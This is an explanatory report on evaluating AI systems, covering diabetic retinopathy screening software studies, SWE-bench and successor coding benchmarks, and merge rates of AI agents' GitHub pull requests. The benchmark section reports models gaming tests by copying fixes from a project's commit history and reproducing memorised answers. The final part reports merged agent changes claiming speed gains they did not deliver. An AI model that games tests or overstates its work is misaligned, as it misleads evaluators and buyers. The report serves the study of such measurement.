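The same software can therefore have a much lower sensitivity under the American rule, because it has to find the faintest signs of disease.

### Seven systems and 23,724 veterans

*Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study* (Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues, 2021) tested seven systems from five companies on 311,604 images from veterans' hospitals in Seattle and Atlanta. All seven had regulatory approval or were in clinical use somewhere, and none of the companies had used these images in development. Measured against the hospitals' original grades, the systems' sensitivity ranged from 51.0% to 85.9% and their specificity from 60.4% to 83.7%.

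Cleland, Tufail and colleagues (2025) reported in *Independent and openly reported head-to-head comparative validation studies of AI medical devices* that these results were worse than the vendors' own. The University of Washington's *AI algorithms detect diabetic eye disease inconsistently* also said that the systems did not perform as well as claimed. It named the five companies (Airdoc, Eyenuk, OphtAI, Retina-AI Health and Retmarker), but at the vendors' request the researchers did not reveal which company made which system. Readers therefore cannot compare any one product's result with its maker's claim.

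Part of the gap probably comes from the rule for counting cases. *The Value of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening with the EyeArt System* (Bhaskaranand, Ramachandra and colleagues, 2019), Eyenuk's own study of 101,710 visits, counted only disease that was more than mild. So did the IDx-DR makers' trial, which found a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, according to *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*, a 2026 review. Lee and colleagues counted 8,465 visits as positive, but only 1,283 of them involved moderate or worse retinopathy. Another 3,321 involved mild retinopathy, and in the remaining 3,861 the hospital's grader could not grade the photographs. If a system read one of those photographs and found no disease, that counted as a miss.

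The hospital grades were also an imperfect reference standard. Three eye doctors regraded the images from a sample of 735 visits without seeing the original grades, and a retina specialist settled their disagreements. Against this stricter standard, the hospitals' own graders had a sensitivity of 82.2% and a specificity of 84.4%. One system, labelled G, did about as well on both measures. Two others had a higher sensitivity, at 92.7%, but raised more false alarms.

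The results for serious disease are harder to excuse. The human graders caught every case of moderate or worse retinopathy in the gradable images from this sample, while three of the seven systems did significantly worse. System A caught only 74.4% of cases of proliferative retinopathy, the stage most likely to cause blindness. That percentage is consistent with 32 of 43 cases. With so few cases, the true rate could be about 60% to 85%, but even 85% would be poor for disease this serious.

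### When software cannot grade a photograph

The systems did better in Atlanta than in Seattle. Staff in Atlanta routinely gave patients drops to widen their pupils and retook poor photographs, and graders there found 2.5% of visits ungradable. In Seattle, where staff did not routinely use the drops, graders found 16.2% of visits ungradable. Differences between the patients may also have contributed to the difference in the systems' performance.

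Google first tested its software in Thailand on 25,326 images from the national screening programme, but the resulting paper, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), covers only gradable images. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used the software. It rejected about a fifth of the images as too poor to grade. Nurses often worked quickly, in rooms they could not properly darken.

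Before the software arrived, a nurse assessed each photograph and an ophthalmologist reviewed it later. Nurses varied in how well they judged the images, but some could read photographs that the software rejected. With the software, nurses had to retake those photographs or send the patient to a specialist on another day. This frustrated nurses who thought the eye looked healthy, and the patient could miss a day's work. Specialist appointments were scarce, since Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients, according to Fudzilla. Google's own researchers took part in this study, and the company publicised it in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, so a developer can itself report that its product works less smoothly in a clinic than in a test.

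An accuracy figure can change a great deal depending on how testers treat photographs the software cannot grade. Suppose 1,000 people attend screening and 100 of them have referable disease. The software cannot grade the photographs of 200 people, 30 with the disease and 170 without it. Among the other 800, it catches 63 of the 70 people with the disease and correctly clears 657 of the 730 without it.

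| Treatment of the 200 rejected patients | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 63/70 = 90% | 657/730 = 90% |
| Counted as alarms | 93/100 = 93% | 657/900 = 73% |
| Counted as cleared | 63/100 = 63% | 827/900 = 92% |

The first row describes a clinic where everyone's photographs are good. The second applies if every patient whose photographs are rejected sees a specialist, and the third applies if those patients go home instead. A vendor could truthfully publish the 90% figures even though a clinic using the same software would have to refer 243 people without the disease instead of 73.

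### Eight named systems in London

The second comparison used far more patients and named the products. For *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025) invited 25 vendors, and eight took part. The researchers ran the eight vendors' software on 1.2 million images from 202,886 consecutive visits to the North East London screening programme in 2021 and 2022. No vendor had used these images for development, and none saw the human grades. The researchers had no commercial interest in any of the systems. As in the Stockholm study of bleed detectors, the software worked on archived images and did not affect anyone's care.

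The reference standard was the programme's final grade for each patient's worse eye, after up to three graders had looked at the photographs. The researchers counted a result as positive if the system found any sign of retinopathy or could not process the images, because a human would have to look at the photographs either way. This is the second row of the example above.

| System | Referable cases caught | Proliferative cases caught | False alarms, no retinopathy | Share of all visits flagged |
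|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 99.5% | 61.4% | 73.5% |
| EyeArt (Eyenuk) | 98.2% | 99.4% | 26.4% | 48.5% |
| Eyecheckup AI | 95.8% | 97.5% | 50.6% | 64.9% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 95.8% | 13.2% | 34.1% |
| DRISTi (Artelus) | 87.2% | 98.7% | 38.9% | 49.8% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 97.1% | 8.6% | 28.3% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 96.8% | 4.3% | 22.8% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 97.7% | 18.2% | 32.7% |

All eight systems caught at least 95.8% of proliferative cases and at least 96.7% of moderate to severe ones. They differed more on referable disease overall, mostly because of mild retinopathy with maculopathy, which is less urgent and accounted for 18,620 of the 24,479 referable visits. Among the 18,887 referable visits by patients with good eyesight, each system missed between 5 and 24 that needed an urgent referral for retinopathy.

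False alarm rates varied much more, and different operating thresholds do not fully explain why. DRISTi and Remidio caught almost the same share of referable cases, but DRISTi flagged 38.9% of visits by people with no retinopathy and Remidio only 8.6%. NEC's software was barely more sensitive than EyeArt but raised more than twice as many false alarms. In London, a false alarm would only mean that a human grades the photographs, as happens now. That is less of a burden than an unnecessary trip to a Thai specialist, but it still reduces the savings. MONA would have removed 77% of visits from the graders' queue, and NEC's software about 26%.

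MONA would have saved grading time but missed about 63 of the 1,978 proliferative cases, compared with about ten for NEC's software. A health service would have to decide how much grading time to use to find the other 53. EyeArt would have found nearly all of them with far fewer false alarms than NEC's software.

Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that the systems did as well as or better than the programme's first-stage human graders on moderate or worse disease. For proliferative disease, the comparison depends on what counts as a correct grade. The graders called 95.8% of these cases referable, which is no better than the weakest system. But the systems got credit for flagging any retinopathy, and by that standard the graders caught 98.4% of the cases, more than five of the eight systems did. The graders also had an advantage, because their own grade sometimes became the final one.

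That final grade can also be wrong. Senior graders check every visit in which the first grader finds retinopathy, but only 10% of those in which the first grader finds none. If software spotted disease that the grader had missed in the other 90%, the researchers would usually have counted it as a false alarm. Such cases might account for a few percentage points, but not for a rate of 61.4%.

The sensitivities for referable disease in the table exclude 5,622 visits whose photographs the human graders could not grade. The programme has such patients reviewed for referral, so one could reasonably expect the software to flag them. When the researchers included these visits, the range of sensitivities fell from 83.7–98.7% to 75.2–97.8%. The programme considers a human grader adequate if sensitivity is above 85%. Including the ungradable visits increases the number of systems that fail to meet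 this standard from two to five of the eight.

MONA's sensitivity fell the most, from 84.2% to 75.2%, because it flagged only 36% of the ungradable visits. It may have been able to read photographs that people could not, or it may have cleared patients it should not have. The study's data can't show which, because nobody knows the true condition of those eyes.

### Results by ethnicity and age

The colour of the retina varies between ethnic groups, so researchers had worried that software developed mainly on white patients would do worse on others. The London programme was a good place to check this because 39% of the visits in the study were by South Asian patients, 32% by white patients and 17% by Black patients.

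The worry proved unfounded for proliferative disease, at least for these eight systems. Each system's sensitivity differed by at most 2.7 percentage points among the three groups and was at least 95.5% in every group. Six of the eight systems were least sensitive for white patients, though most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

Results for milder disease were less even between white and Black patients. Retmarker caught 87.6% of referable cases in white patients and 80.3% in Black patients, while DRISTi caught 91.0% and 83.9%. False alarm rates also differed, but not in a consistent direction. According to the study's *Supplementary appendix*, DRISTi wrongly flagged 50.3% of white patients' visits without retinopathy and 32.6% of Black patients', while EyeArt wrongly flagged 23.2% and 36.2%. White patients were older on average, and both systems raised more false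 alarms in older people, so age could explain some of DRISTi's difference but not EyeArt's higher rate in Black patients.

Age made a larger difference than ethnicity. DRISTi's false alarm rate rose from 18.9% among people aged 30–44 to 63.2% among those aged 75 and over. MONA's sensitivity for referable disease was 90.2% in people under 30 and 76.2% in the oldest group, or 59.1% with ungradable visits included. Cataracts and small pupils make older people's retinas harder to photograph, and human graders also struggle with these images. In two London programmes, first-stage graders recognised as referable 99.4% of active proliferative cases in people under 30 and 91.7% in those aged 75 and over.

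### Why London's results look better than the veterans'

The lowest sensitivity was 51.0% in the American study and 83.7% in London four years later, but the difference may not reflect better systems, because the two figures use different definitions of a positive case. The London appendix also gives results for any retinopathy or an ungradable photograph, which is close to the American definition.

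| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| US veterans, American rule | 51.0–85.9% | 60.4–83.7% |
| London, English rule | 83.7–98.7% | 30.5–86.5% |
| London, close to the American rule | 57.6–96.3% | 38.6–95.7% |

Under this rule, the lowest London sensitivity is 57.6%, so the definition of referable disease accounts for most of the difference at the bottom of the range. It explains much less at the top, where the highest figure falls only from 98.7% to 96.3%. The match is also inexact because ungradable visits made up 46% of the positive cases in the American study and 8% in London, where staff use drops to widen patients' pupils.

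The definition of referable disease cannot explain the results for proliferative disease, which is referable under both rules. The weakest American result was 74.4%, and the weakest in London was 95.8%. Poor photographs are not an obvious explanation, because Lee and colleagues used only gradable images for this comparison. Chance may have contributed, since they had so few proliferative cases, but even the upper end of system A's range is well below every London result.

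Newer software and self-selection by vendors are both plausible explanations. Lee and colleagues had invited 23 companies, so most vendors stayed out of each study. The American researchers offered anonymity to encourage companies to take part, whereas vendors in London had to let their results be published under their own names. Vendors' reasons for withdrawing from the London study included a lack of confidence that their software would do well on its images. Google and the maker of IDx-DR were invited to both studies but took part in neither. London's results are therefore good evidence about eight products, but probably overstate how well commercial systems as a whole perform.

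Eyenuk, OphtAI and Retmarker took part in both studies, and all three caught at least 95.8% of proliferative cases in London. If system A belonged to one of them, its software has probably improved a great deal. Airdoc and Retina-AI Health, the other two companies in the American study, were invited to London but did not take part. If system A belonged to one of those two, nobody has shown that it improved. Cleland and colleagues want named comparisons to become routine. They object to anonymity because buyers learn that some products are worse than others but not which ones.

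## SWE-bench: patches that pass the tests and patches maintainers would merge

Human graders supplied the reference standard in the eye-screening studies, but developers of AI coding systems usually rely on automated tests, which run quickly and need no reviewer. The best-known benchmark of this kind, SWE-bench Verified, contains 500 tasks from real open-source software. A system that scores 60% has passed the tests for 300 of them, but it may not be able to resolve 60% of the problems in an ordinary software project. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), Whitfill, Wu and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined this by showing AI-written patches to people who maintain the projects.

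### How the tasks and tests work

Projects on the website GitHub keep public lists of issues, which are reports of faults or requests for features. Someone with a solution submits a pull request, a proposed change to the code, and the project's maintainers either accept (merge) or refuse it. The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects, according to its website. Each task comes from a merged pull request that included tests. The AI system receives the issue and the unfixed code, but not the tests that its patch has to pass.

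Developers had written these tests to check one particular fix, so some could unfairly fail a patch that solved the problem differently. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The reported problem was that the software ignored a setting called "copy". To pass, a patch had to display a warning in the exact words the developers had agreed on in a discussion the AI system couldn't see.

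To remove flawed tasks from SWE-bench, OpenAI and the benchmark's creators had 93 software developers review 1,699 tasks. Three developers reviewed each task, and OpenAI discarded it if any of them found a serious flaw. This eliminated 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI chose 500 of the rest for SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scored 33.2% on the new set, compared with 16% on the original. Easier tasks may explain part of the rise, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the original benchmark had understated what AI systems could do.

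The 500 tasks are still a narrow sample of programming work. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, found that nearly half came from a single project, the web framework Django, and that 87% were bug fixes. The reviewers estimated that an experienced engineer could complete about 90% of the 500 tasks in under an hour. Scores also depend on the scaffold, the software that lets a model search files, edit them and run commands. DeepSeek reported 57.6% for its R1-0528 model with one scaffold, while Brand and Denain's organisation, Epoch AI, measured 33% with another.

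### Scores in product announcements

SWE-bench Verified scores soon became standard in announcements of new models. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic include them among their headline results. It also cites a survey of 100 corporate technology chiefs in which outside benchmark scores were a routine part of choosing a model. Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganises a team around the product. The director could be wrong about how much of the team's work the product can do, even if the score is accurate.

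When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it noted beside the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a successor benchmark, that laboratories had seen evidence of memorisation. Anthropic included a similar footnote in its release of Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on a private benchmark, "Expert-SWE (Internal)". It did not disclose what the tasks were or how it had checked them, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the benchmark has the same faults as the public ones.

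### Four maintainers and 296 AI patches

METR recruited two active maintainers from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx (a documentation tool) and one from pytest (a testing tool). These three projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The patches came from five models that Epoch AI had already run on the benchmark: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

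The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, much as they would in their ordinary work, and either accepted each one or requested changes. They could not run the project's usual automated checks, so METR told them that the patches had passed tests. METR also asked them to overlook the absence of new tests, which a project would normally require. This favoured the AI systems, which had not been told to write any.

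METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged. The maintainers knew that people had written some of the patches but not which ones. This blinding was imperfect because AI-written code can have a recognisable style and a maintainer might remember a patch already in the project.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. Their standards were therefore stricter, or less consistent, than the merge history suggests, and it would be unfair to expect the AI patches to reach 100%. METR adjusted for this by dividing the AI systems' acceptance rate by the human one:

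adjusted rate = AI patches accepted / human patches accepted = 34% / 68% = 50%

A model with 34% of its patches accepted thus gets an adjusted rate of 50%, meaning that its patches were accepted half as often as the human patches. The adjustment doesn't change the benchmark scores, because all the human patches pass the tests.

Before the adjustment, the share of patches that passed the tests was on average 34.9 percentage points higher than the share maintainers would merge. After it, the gap was 24.2 points. These figures imply that about 58% of the AI patches passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR counted every patch that failed the tests as refused.

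METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. The averages imply that maintainers rejected about 60% of these patches, or about 42% after adjusting for the human baseline. "Roughly half" is a fair summary, but 60% is the better estimate of how often a maintainer would reject a patch that passes the tests.

The baseline is the least certain part of the calculation. It rests on only 47 human patches, so the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, and METR's published margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The adjusted gap would be about 15 points if the rate were 54% and 29 points if it were 80%, so the gap is real, but 24.2 points is a less precise estimate than it appears.

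Many of the human patches that maintainers refused needed only small changes. The maintainers also estimated how close each patch was to being mergeable, and they put about 85% of the human patches at least 80% of the way there. METR repeated the analysis using this more lenient standard instead of acceptance. The AI systems' scores were still about half of what the tests indicated, so refusals over small changes do not explain the result.

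### Why maintainers refused working code

Maintainers gave three main reasons for refusing patches: the patch didn't fix the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was too poor, for instance because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. The tests missed the first two kinds of error, and they were never meant to measure code quality.

The mix of reasons for rejection changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that did not fix the problem. With Claude Opus 4, many patches that would previously have failed the tests passed, and maintainers rejected them only for poor quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in quality. GPT-5 wrote considerably lower-quality code than the Anthropic models, a difference that is not visible in test scores.

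The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. One maintainer reviewed all the pytest patches, so the larger gap there may reflect either higher project standards or a stricter reviewer.

METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. Both estimates are rough because most tasks in the benchmark are short, but METR considers the large difference between them reliable.

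The evidence on whether the gap is growing is much weaker, and five models are too few to establish a trend. The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5 points, so chance could explain the difference. Among only the models that were the best available at release, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn, the acceptance rate rose faster than the test score.

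### What the study leaves open

Each AI system had one attempt and never saw the maintainers' comments. Human contributors usually revise their work after a review, and the 47 human patches had already been through that process. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and suggests that better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. An AI system that can respond to comments might close much of the gap, though maintainers would have to spend time writing those comments.

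The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in 2025, and coding systems have improved greatly since then. Nobody appears to have repeated the study with models from 2026, so the 24.2-point gap is not a reliable estimate for current products, which could have a smaller one.

METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025) similarly found that, on 18 larger tasks, AI systems often wrote code that worked but that nobody could use as it stood, because of problems with tests, formatting or general quality. METR's own staff reviewed that code, so the 2026 study's use of outside maintainers considerably strengthened the finding.

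### OpenAI's case against its own benchmark

By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9%, and progress had slowed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the tasks. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks.

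In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One task was to make pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of code, use the type labels in a program. The tests tried to load a function called "get_annotation", a name the issue never mentioned, so a working solution with a different function name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description did not mention. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a pull request that fixed three faults.

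OpenAI found faults in 59.4% of the tasks it picked out because its model struggled with them. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%. Eight months earlier, Brand and Denain had put the share of faulty tasks at 5–10%, after checking 40 that none of five leading systems had solved. Even by OpenAI's count, most of the tasks had no known flaw. But if the 82 were impossible without inside knowledge, a system without it could score at most about 84%. The best system had already reached 80.9%, so further gains would be weak evidence of programming ability.

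METR's results seem to conflict with this audit. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a patch they would have merged. The sample was small and not random. The two studies also measured different things, since a test can wrongly reject some correct solutions even when the patch under review is bad for other reasons.

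### Contamination

OpenAI's other objection was contamination. The benchmark's tasks come from public projects, and AI developers routinely train models on public code. A model's training data may therefore include the issue, the human fix and the notes announcing it. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its engineers considered almost impossible. One task required a new setting called "edit_only", which the task description did not ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added a setting with that name around version 4.1.

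OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per task to test what they had memorized. All three reproduced the human-written fix or details of the task description for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash identified the bug and reproduced the corrected code and the line numbers of the change when given only a task's ID. GPT-5 had access to the answers and could have revealed them in its prompts, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest examples for leaks.

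This is convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the answers. It does not show how many points contamination added to their scores, because OpenAI published examples rather than a count of affected tasks. A model that remembers a fix might also have been able to write it unaided. Ganhotra cites stronger evidence of the effect on scores from two older coding benchmarks. On these, Riddell, Ni and Cohan found gaps of 32% to 62.5% between models' results on the examples most and least similar to their training data. Unusually easy or common problems could account for some of that difference.

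OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the older benchmark "Flawed".

### The replacement lasted five months

On the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI audited this benchmark too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents with access to each project's code then examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken (27.4% of all tasks). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task independently and counted 249 as broken (34.1%). In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

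The top score of 80.3% is surprisingly high given these counts. The engineers judged only 65.9% of the tasks to be sound, and found that another 9.4% have tests so weak that an incomplete fix can pass. Even if the best system passed all of these, 75.3% in total, it must also have passed at least another 5% of the tasks despite unfair tests or misleading instructions. By the agents' count, that minimum is a little under 4%. The system could have passed these tasks by guessing well what the developers wanted, but it could also have memorized the answers.

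The analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because some models had copied fixes from the project's commit history, the record of changes to its code, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Copying an answer from the test materials differs from contamination, where the answer is in the training data, but it also raises the score without showing any skill at repairing code.

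OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, had scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on the other tests in Artificial Analysis's index. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with a newer benchmark called DeepSWE, Codex's overall score rose from 65 to 76, and it overtook Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.8, which scored 73. Changing one component of the index could therefore have changed which product a buyer chose.

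### Errors in both directions

The faults in these benchmarks do not all make AI systems look better than they are:

| Fault | What happens to a patch | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Test requires an unstated name or wording | A good patch fails | Too low |
| Test checks features the task never mentions | A good patch fails | Too low |
| Instructions contradict the test | A patch that follows them fails | Too low |
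| Test covers too little | A wrong or incomplete patch passes | Too high |
| Model has seen the answer or can look it up | A patch passes without the model solving the task | Too high |
| Test ignores the quality of the code | A working patch passes that maintainers would refuse | Too high, as a guide to merging |

The mismatch in the third row can be as small as one character. The Decoder reports that in a task from the OpenLibrary project, the instructions specified one space but the hidden test required two.

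A low score can therefore come from bad tests as well as bad patches. *What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) measured how much unstated requirements matter in SWE-Milestone, another coding benchmark. When the tests for a unit of work depended on a name or file location that nobody could infer, the unit failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar units without that problem. Removing the affected tests did not change the overall ranking of the systems. Such faults may mislead people choosing between products less than copied answers do, because copying helps only the systems that copy.

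Adding more tests catches more bad patches, but it can also create unfair requirements, and some bad patches still pass. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) examined 60 patches to Django that had passed SWE-bench Verified but failed a strengthened set of tests. The researchers checked them by hand and found that eight were correct. Seven of those had failed over a detail that the issue did not specify, such as the text of a message, and one had failed because the test itself was broken. Of another 30 patches that had passed both sets of tests, three turned out to be wrong. The researchers had selected these patches, so the figures are not error rates for the whole benchmark.

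### Newer benchmarks

Several benchmarks released in 2026 try to avoid these problems:

| Benchmark | Source of the tasks | Leading score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (May) | 113 new tasks, written for the benchmark | GPT-5.5, 70% |
| Real-SWE (September) | Ten tasks from companies' private code | Claude Fable 5.1, 38.8% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (October) | Tasks written by maintainers for their own projects | Claude Opus 5.5, 45.5% |

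Datacurve, the company that made DeepSWE, never submitted its solutions to the projects, which makes contamination less likely. Epoch AI notes that DeepSWE's tests check how the code behaves instead of looking for a particular implementation. Datacurve also audited SWE-Bench Pro and, according to VentureBeat, found that the automated grader gave the wrong verdict on about a third of the attempts Datacurve reviewed. Datacurve had an interest in finding fault with a rival benchmark, but OpenAI's audit later reached a similar conclusion about the tasks.

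Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) covers the kind of code most programmers are paid to work on, such as billing and tax calculations. It has only ten tasks; otherwise it would be the best check on whether public benchmarks overstate performance on private code. The top score, 38.8%, could be low because the code was unfamiliar to the models or because the tasks were harder.

FrontierCode comes closest to METR's question. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's findings as a reason for building it. The researchers work for Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote the tasks and listed the faults that would make them refuse a patch. Automated tests check for some of these faults, and a language model checks for others, such as code that breaks the project's conventions.

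One task was to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of each long warning and the old method for the rest. The output was the same either way, so the patch would have passed an ordinary test. But if someone later changed the function to send warnings somewhere else, only the first line of each long warning would go there. The maintainer had made this a reason to reject a patch.

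*SWE-Gate* (2026) turns requirements that maintainers raised in real reviews into automated tests, and many patches that pass the ordinary tests fail these. Like FrontierCode, it supports METR's finding, but neither replicates METR's study, because neither had maintainers review the finished patches and decide whether to merge them.

Claude Opus 5.5's FrontierCode score of 45.5% is an average of points, not the share of its patches that maintainers would accept. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a patch with any fault that would block a merge scores zero, and an acceptable patch can lose points for lesser flaws. The share of the model's patches that met the maintainers' minimum standard must therefore be at least 45.5%.

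## Coding assistants in use: pull requests on GitHub and trials with developers

METR asked maintainers whether they would merge patches for old benchmark tasks. On GitHub, maintainers actually decide whether to merge pull requests from AI coding agents, and anyone can look up the outcome. It is harder to say which outcomes count as errors. A maintainer may reject a pull request, or merge it and later revert it. Merged code may need repeated repairs or contain a security flaw. Even code that works perfectly may take a developer longer to produce with AI than by hand. Researchers have measured each of these problems, and an agent that does well on one measure can do badly on another.

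### How often projects merge agents' requests

Most of the evidence comes from AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub. One release contains 930,292 requests (Russo, 2026, *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*). Most studies use a smaller set of 33,596 requests from projects with more than 100 GitHub stars. Five agents opened these requests between December 2024 and July 2025, so the results describe much older products than those on sale at the end of 2026.

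Projects merged 71% of the 33,596 requests, as Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, report. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, used AIDev to find Python projects and collected their requests up to November 2025. The two studies rank the agents differently:

| Agent | Merged, all languages (Ehsani and colleagues) | Merged, Python projects (Mazloomzadeh and colleagues) |
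|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 83% | 90% |
| Cursor | 65% | 54% |
| Claude Code | 59% | 76% |
| Devin | 54% | 38% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43% | 69% |

Copilot ranks last in one study and third in the other. The Python study covers a later period and includes only closed requests, while the first study counts requests that were still open as not merged. The published figures don't show how much each difference affects Copilot's rank.

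A third study, *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), found that projects accepted 83.8% of Claude Code's pull requests and 91.0% of human ones. Published merge rates for Claude Code therefore range from 59% to 84%. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes the human requests as coming from the same authors and projects, and cites an earlier AIDev comparison in which agents' requests also did worse than human ones. Codex did better than humans in the data Kraishan analysed in *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), where projects merged 83% of its requests and 76% of human requests.

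The rate also depends on which requests researchers include. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) started from closed requests in AIDev projects with at least 500 stars, and 61% of those requests had been merged. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) looked only at bug fixes, excluded Codex, and found that projects had rejected 46% of the fixes.

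### Why a merge rate is not an error rate

Ehsani and colleagues found that projects merged 84% of agents' documentation changes, 64% of their bug fixes and 55% of their attempts to make software faster. An agent used mainly for documentation will therefore look better than one used mainly for bugs. But the mix of task types does not explain the gap between Codex and Copilot. If Copilot had been given Codex's mix and kept its own merge rate for each type, its overall rate would still have been about 43%. The task labels are broad, so Copilot may have received harder bugs than Codex.

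Who opens the request also matters. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open requests through the developer's account, while Copilot and Devin use their own. If a developer discards a bad attempt before opening a request, that failure doesn't appear in the data. Developers can also approve their own agent's work. In Russo's comparison, project owners or members started at least 44% of the agents' requests and wrote 28% of the human ones.

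Many merges involved little or no visible review. More than half of the agents' merged requests were accepted within six minutes of being opened. Projects merged 9.6% of agents' requests within two minutes with no recorded review or comment, compared with 2.9% of human requests. Codex, the agent with the highest merge rate, also had the least recorded review in Kraishan's data, with review records for only 5.4% of its requests, compared with 51.2% of Copilot's. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) kept only the 7,156 of the 33,596 requests that were closed, came from projects with certain open licences, and had a review or comment from someone other than their creator.

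Projects differ in their habits too. Russo measured this with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in an outcome that lies between projects rather than between requests to the same project:

intraclass correlation = variance between projects / (variance between projects + variance within projects)

Russo measured how much a request's outcome depended on the project, on a scale from 0 (all projects treat requests alike) to 1 (the project alone decides the outcome). The figure was 0.39 for the time a request waited before someone merged or closed it. It was about 0.26 for rejection, after Russo had allowed for the agent, the type and size of the change, and the project's popularity, language and activity. If a typical project rejects 25% of agents' requests, a figure of 0.26 implies that a project one standard deviation stricter would reject about 49% of similar requests,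 and a project one standard deviation more lenient would reject about 10%. That spread is as wide as the gap between Codex and Copilot.

Projects also varied more in how they treated agents than in how they treated people. In the 280 projects where Russo compared the two groups, his measure of how much rejection varied between projects was 0.27 for agents and 0.13 for humans. He could not establish why. Only seven of 316 projects had a written policy on AI contributions in force when an agent's request arrived, too few to test whether such policies explain the difference.

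Pull requests are often rejected for reasons other than faulty code. Ehsani and colleagues read 600 rejected requests to find the main reason for each. In 38% of cases no person had engaged with the request, and in 23% another request already covered the same work. Faults in the code accounted for 22%, mostly failed builds or tests. If these shares held for every unmerged request, only about 6% of all the agents' requests would have failed because of known code faults. That is a rough minimum, because the requests nobody looked at must have included some bad code.

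Merged requests can be wrong as well. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, studied agents' attempts to make software faster, where an ordinary test can pass even if the speed has not changed. They re-ran 30 merged changes and found that 18 delivered the claimed improvement, three improved speed by less than claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or made speed worse. Fourteen of the 30 changed how the program behaved on inputs that the tests did not cover. The researchers also managed to re-run 23 rejected changes, of which only six delivered the claimed improvement. Maintainers may have filtered out some of the worse work, but the comparison is rough because the researchers selected the two groups differently.

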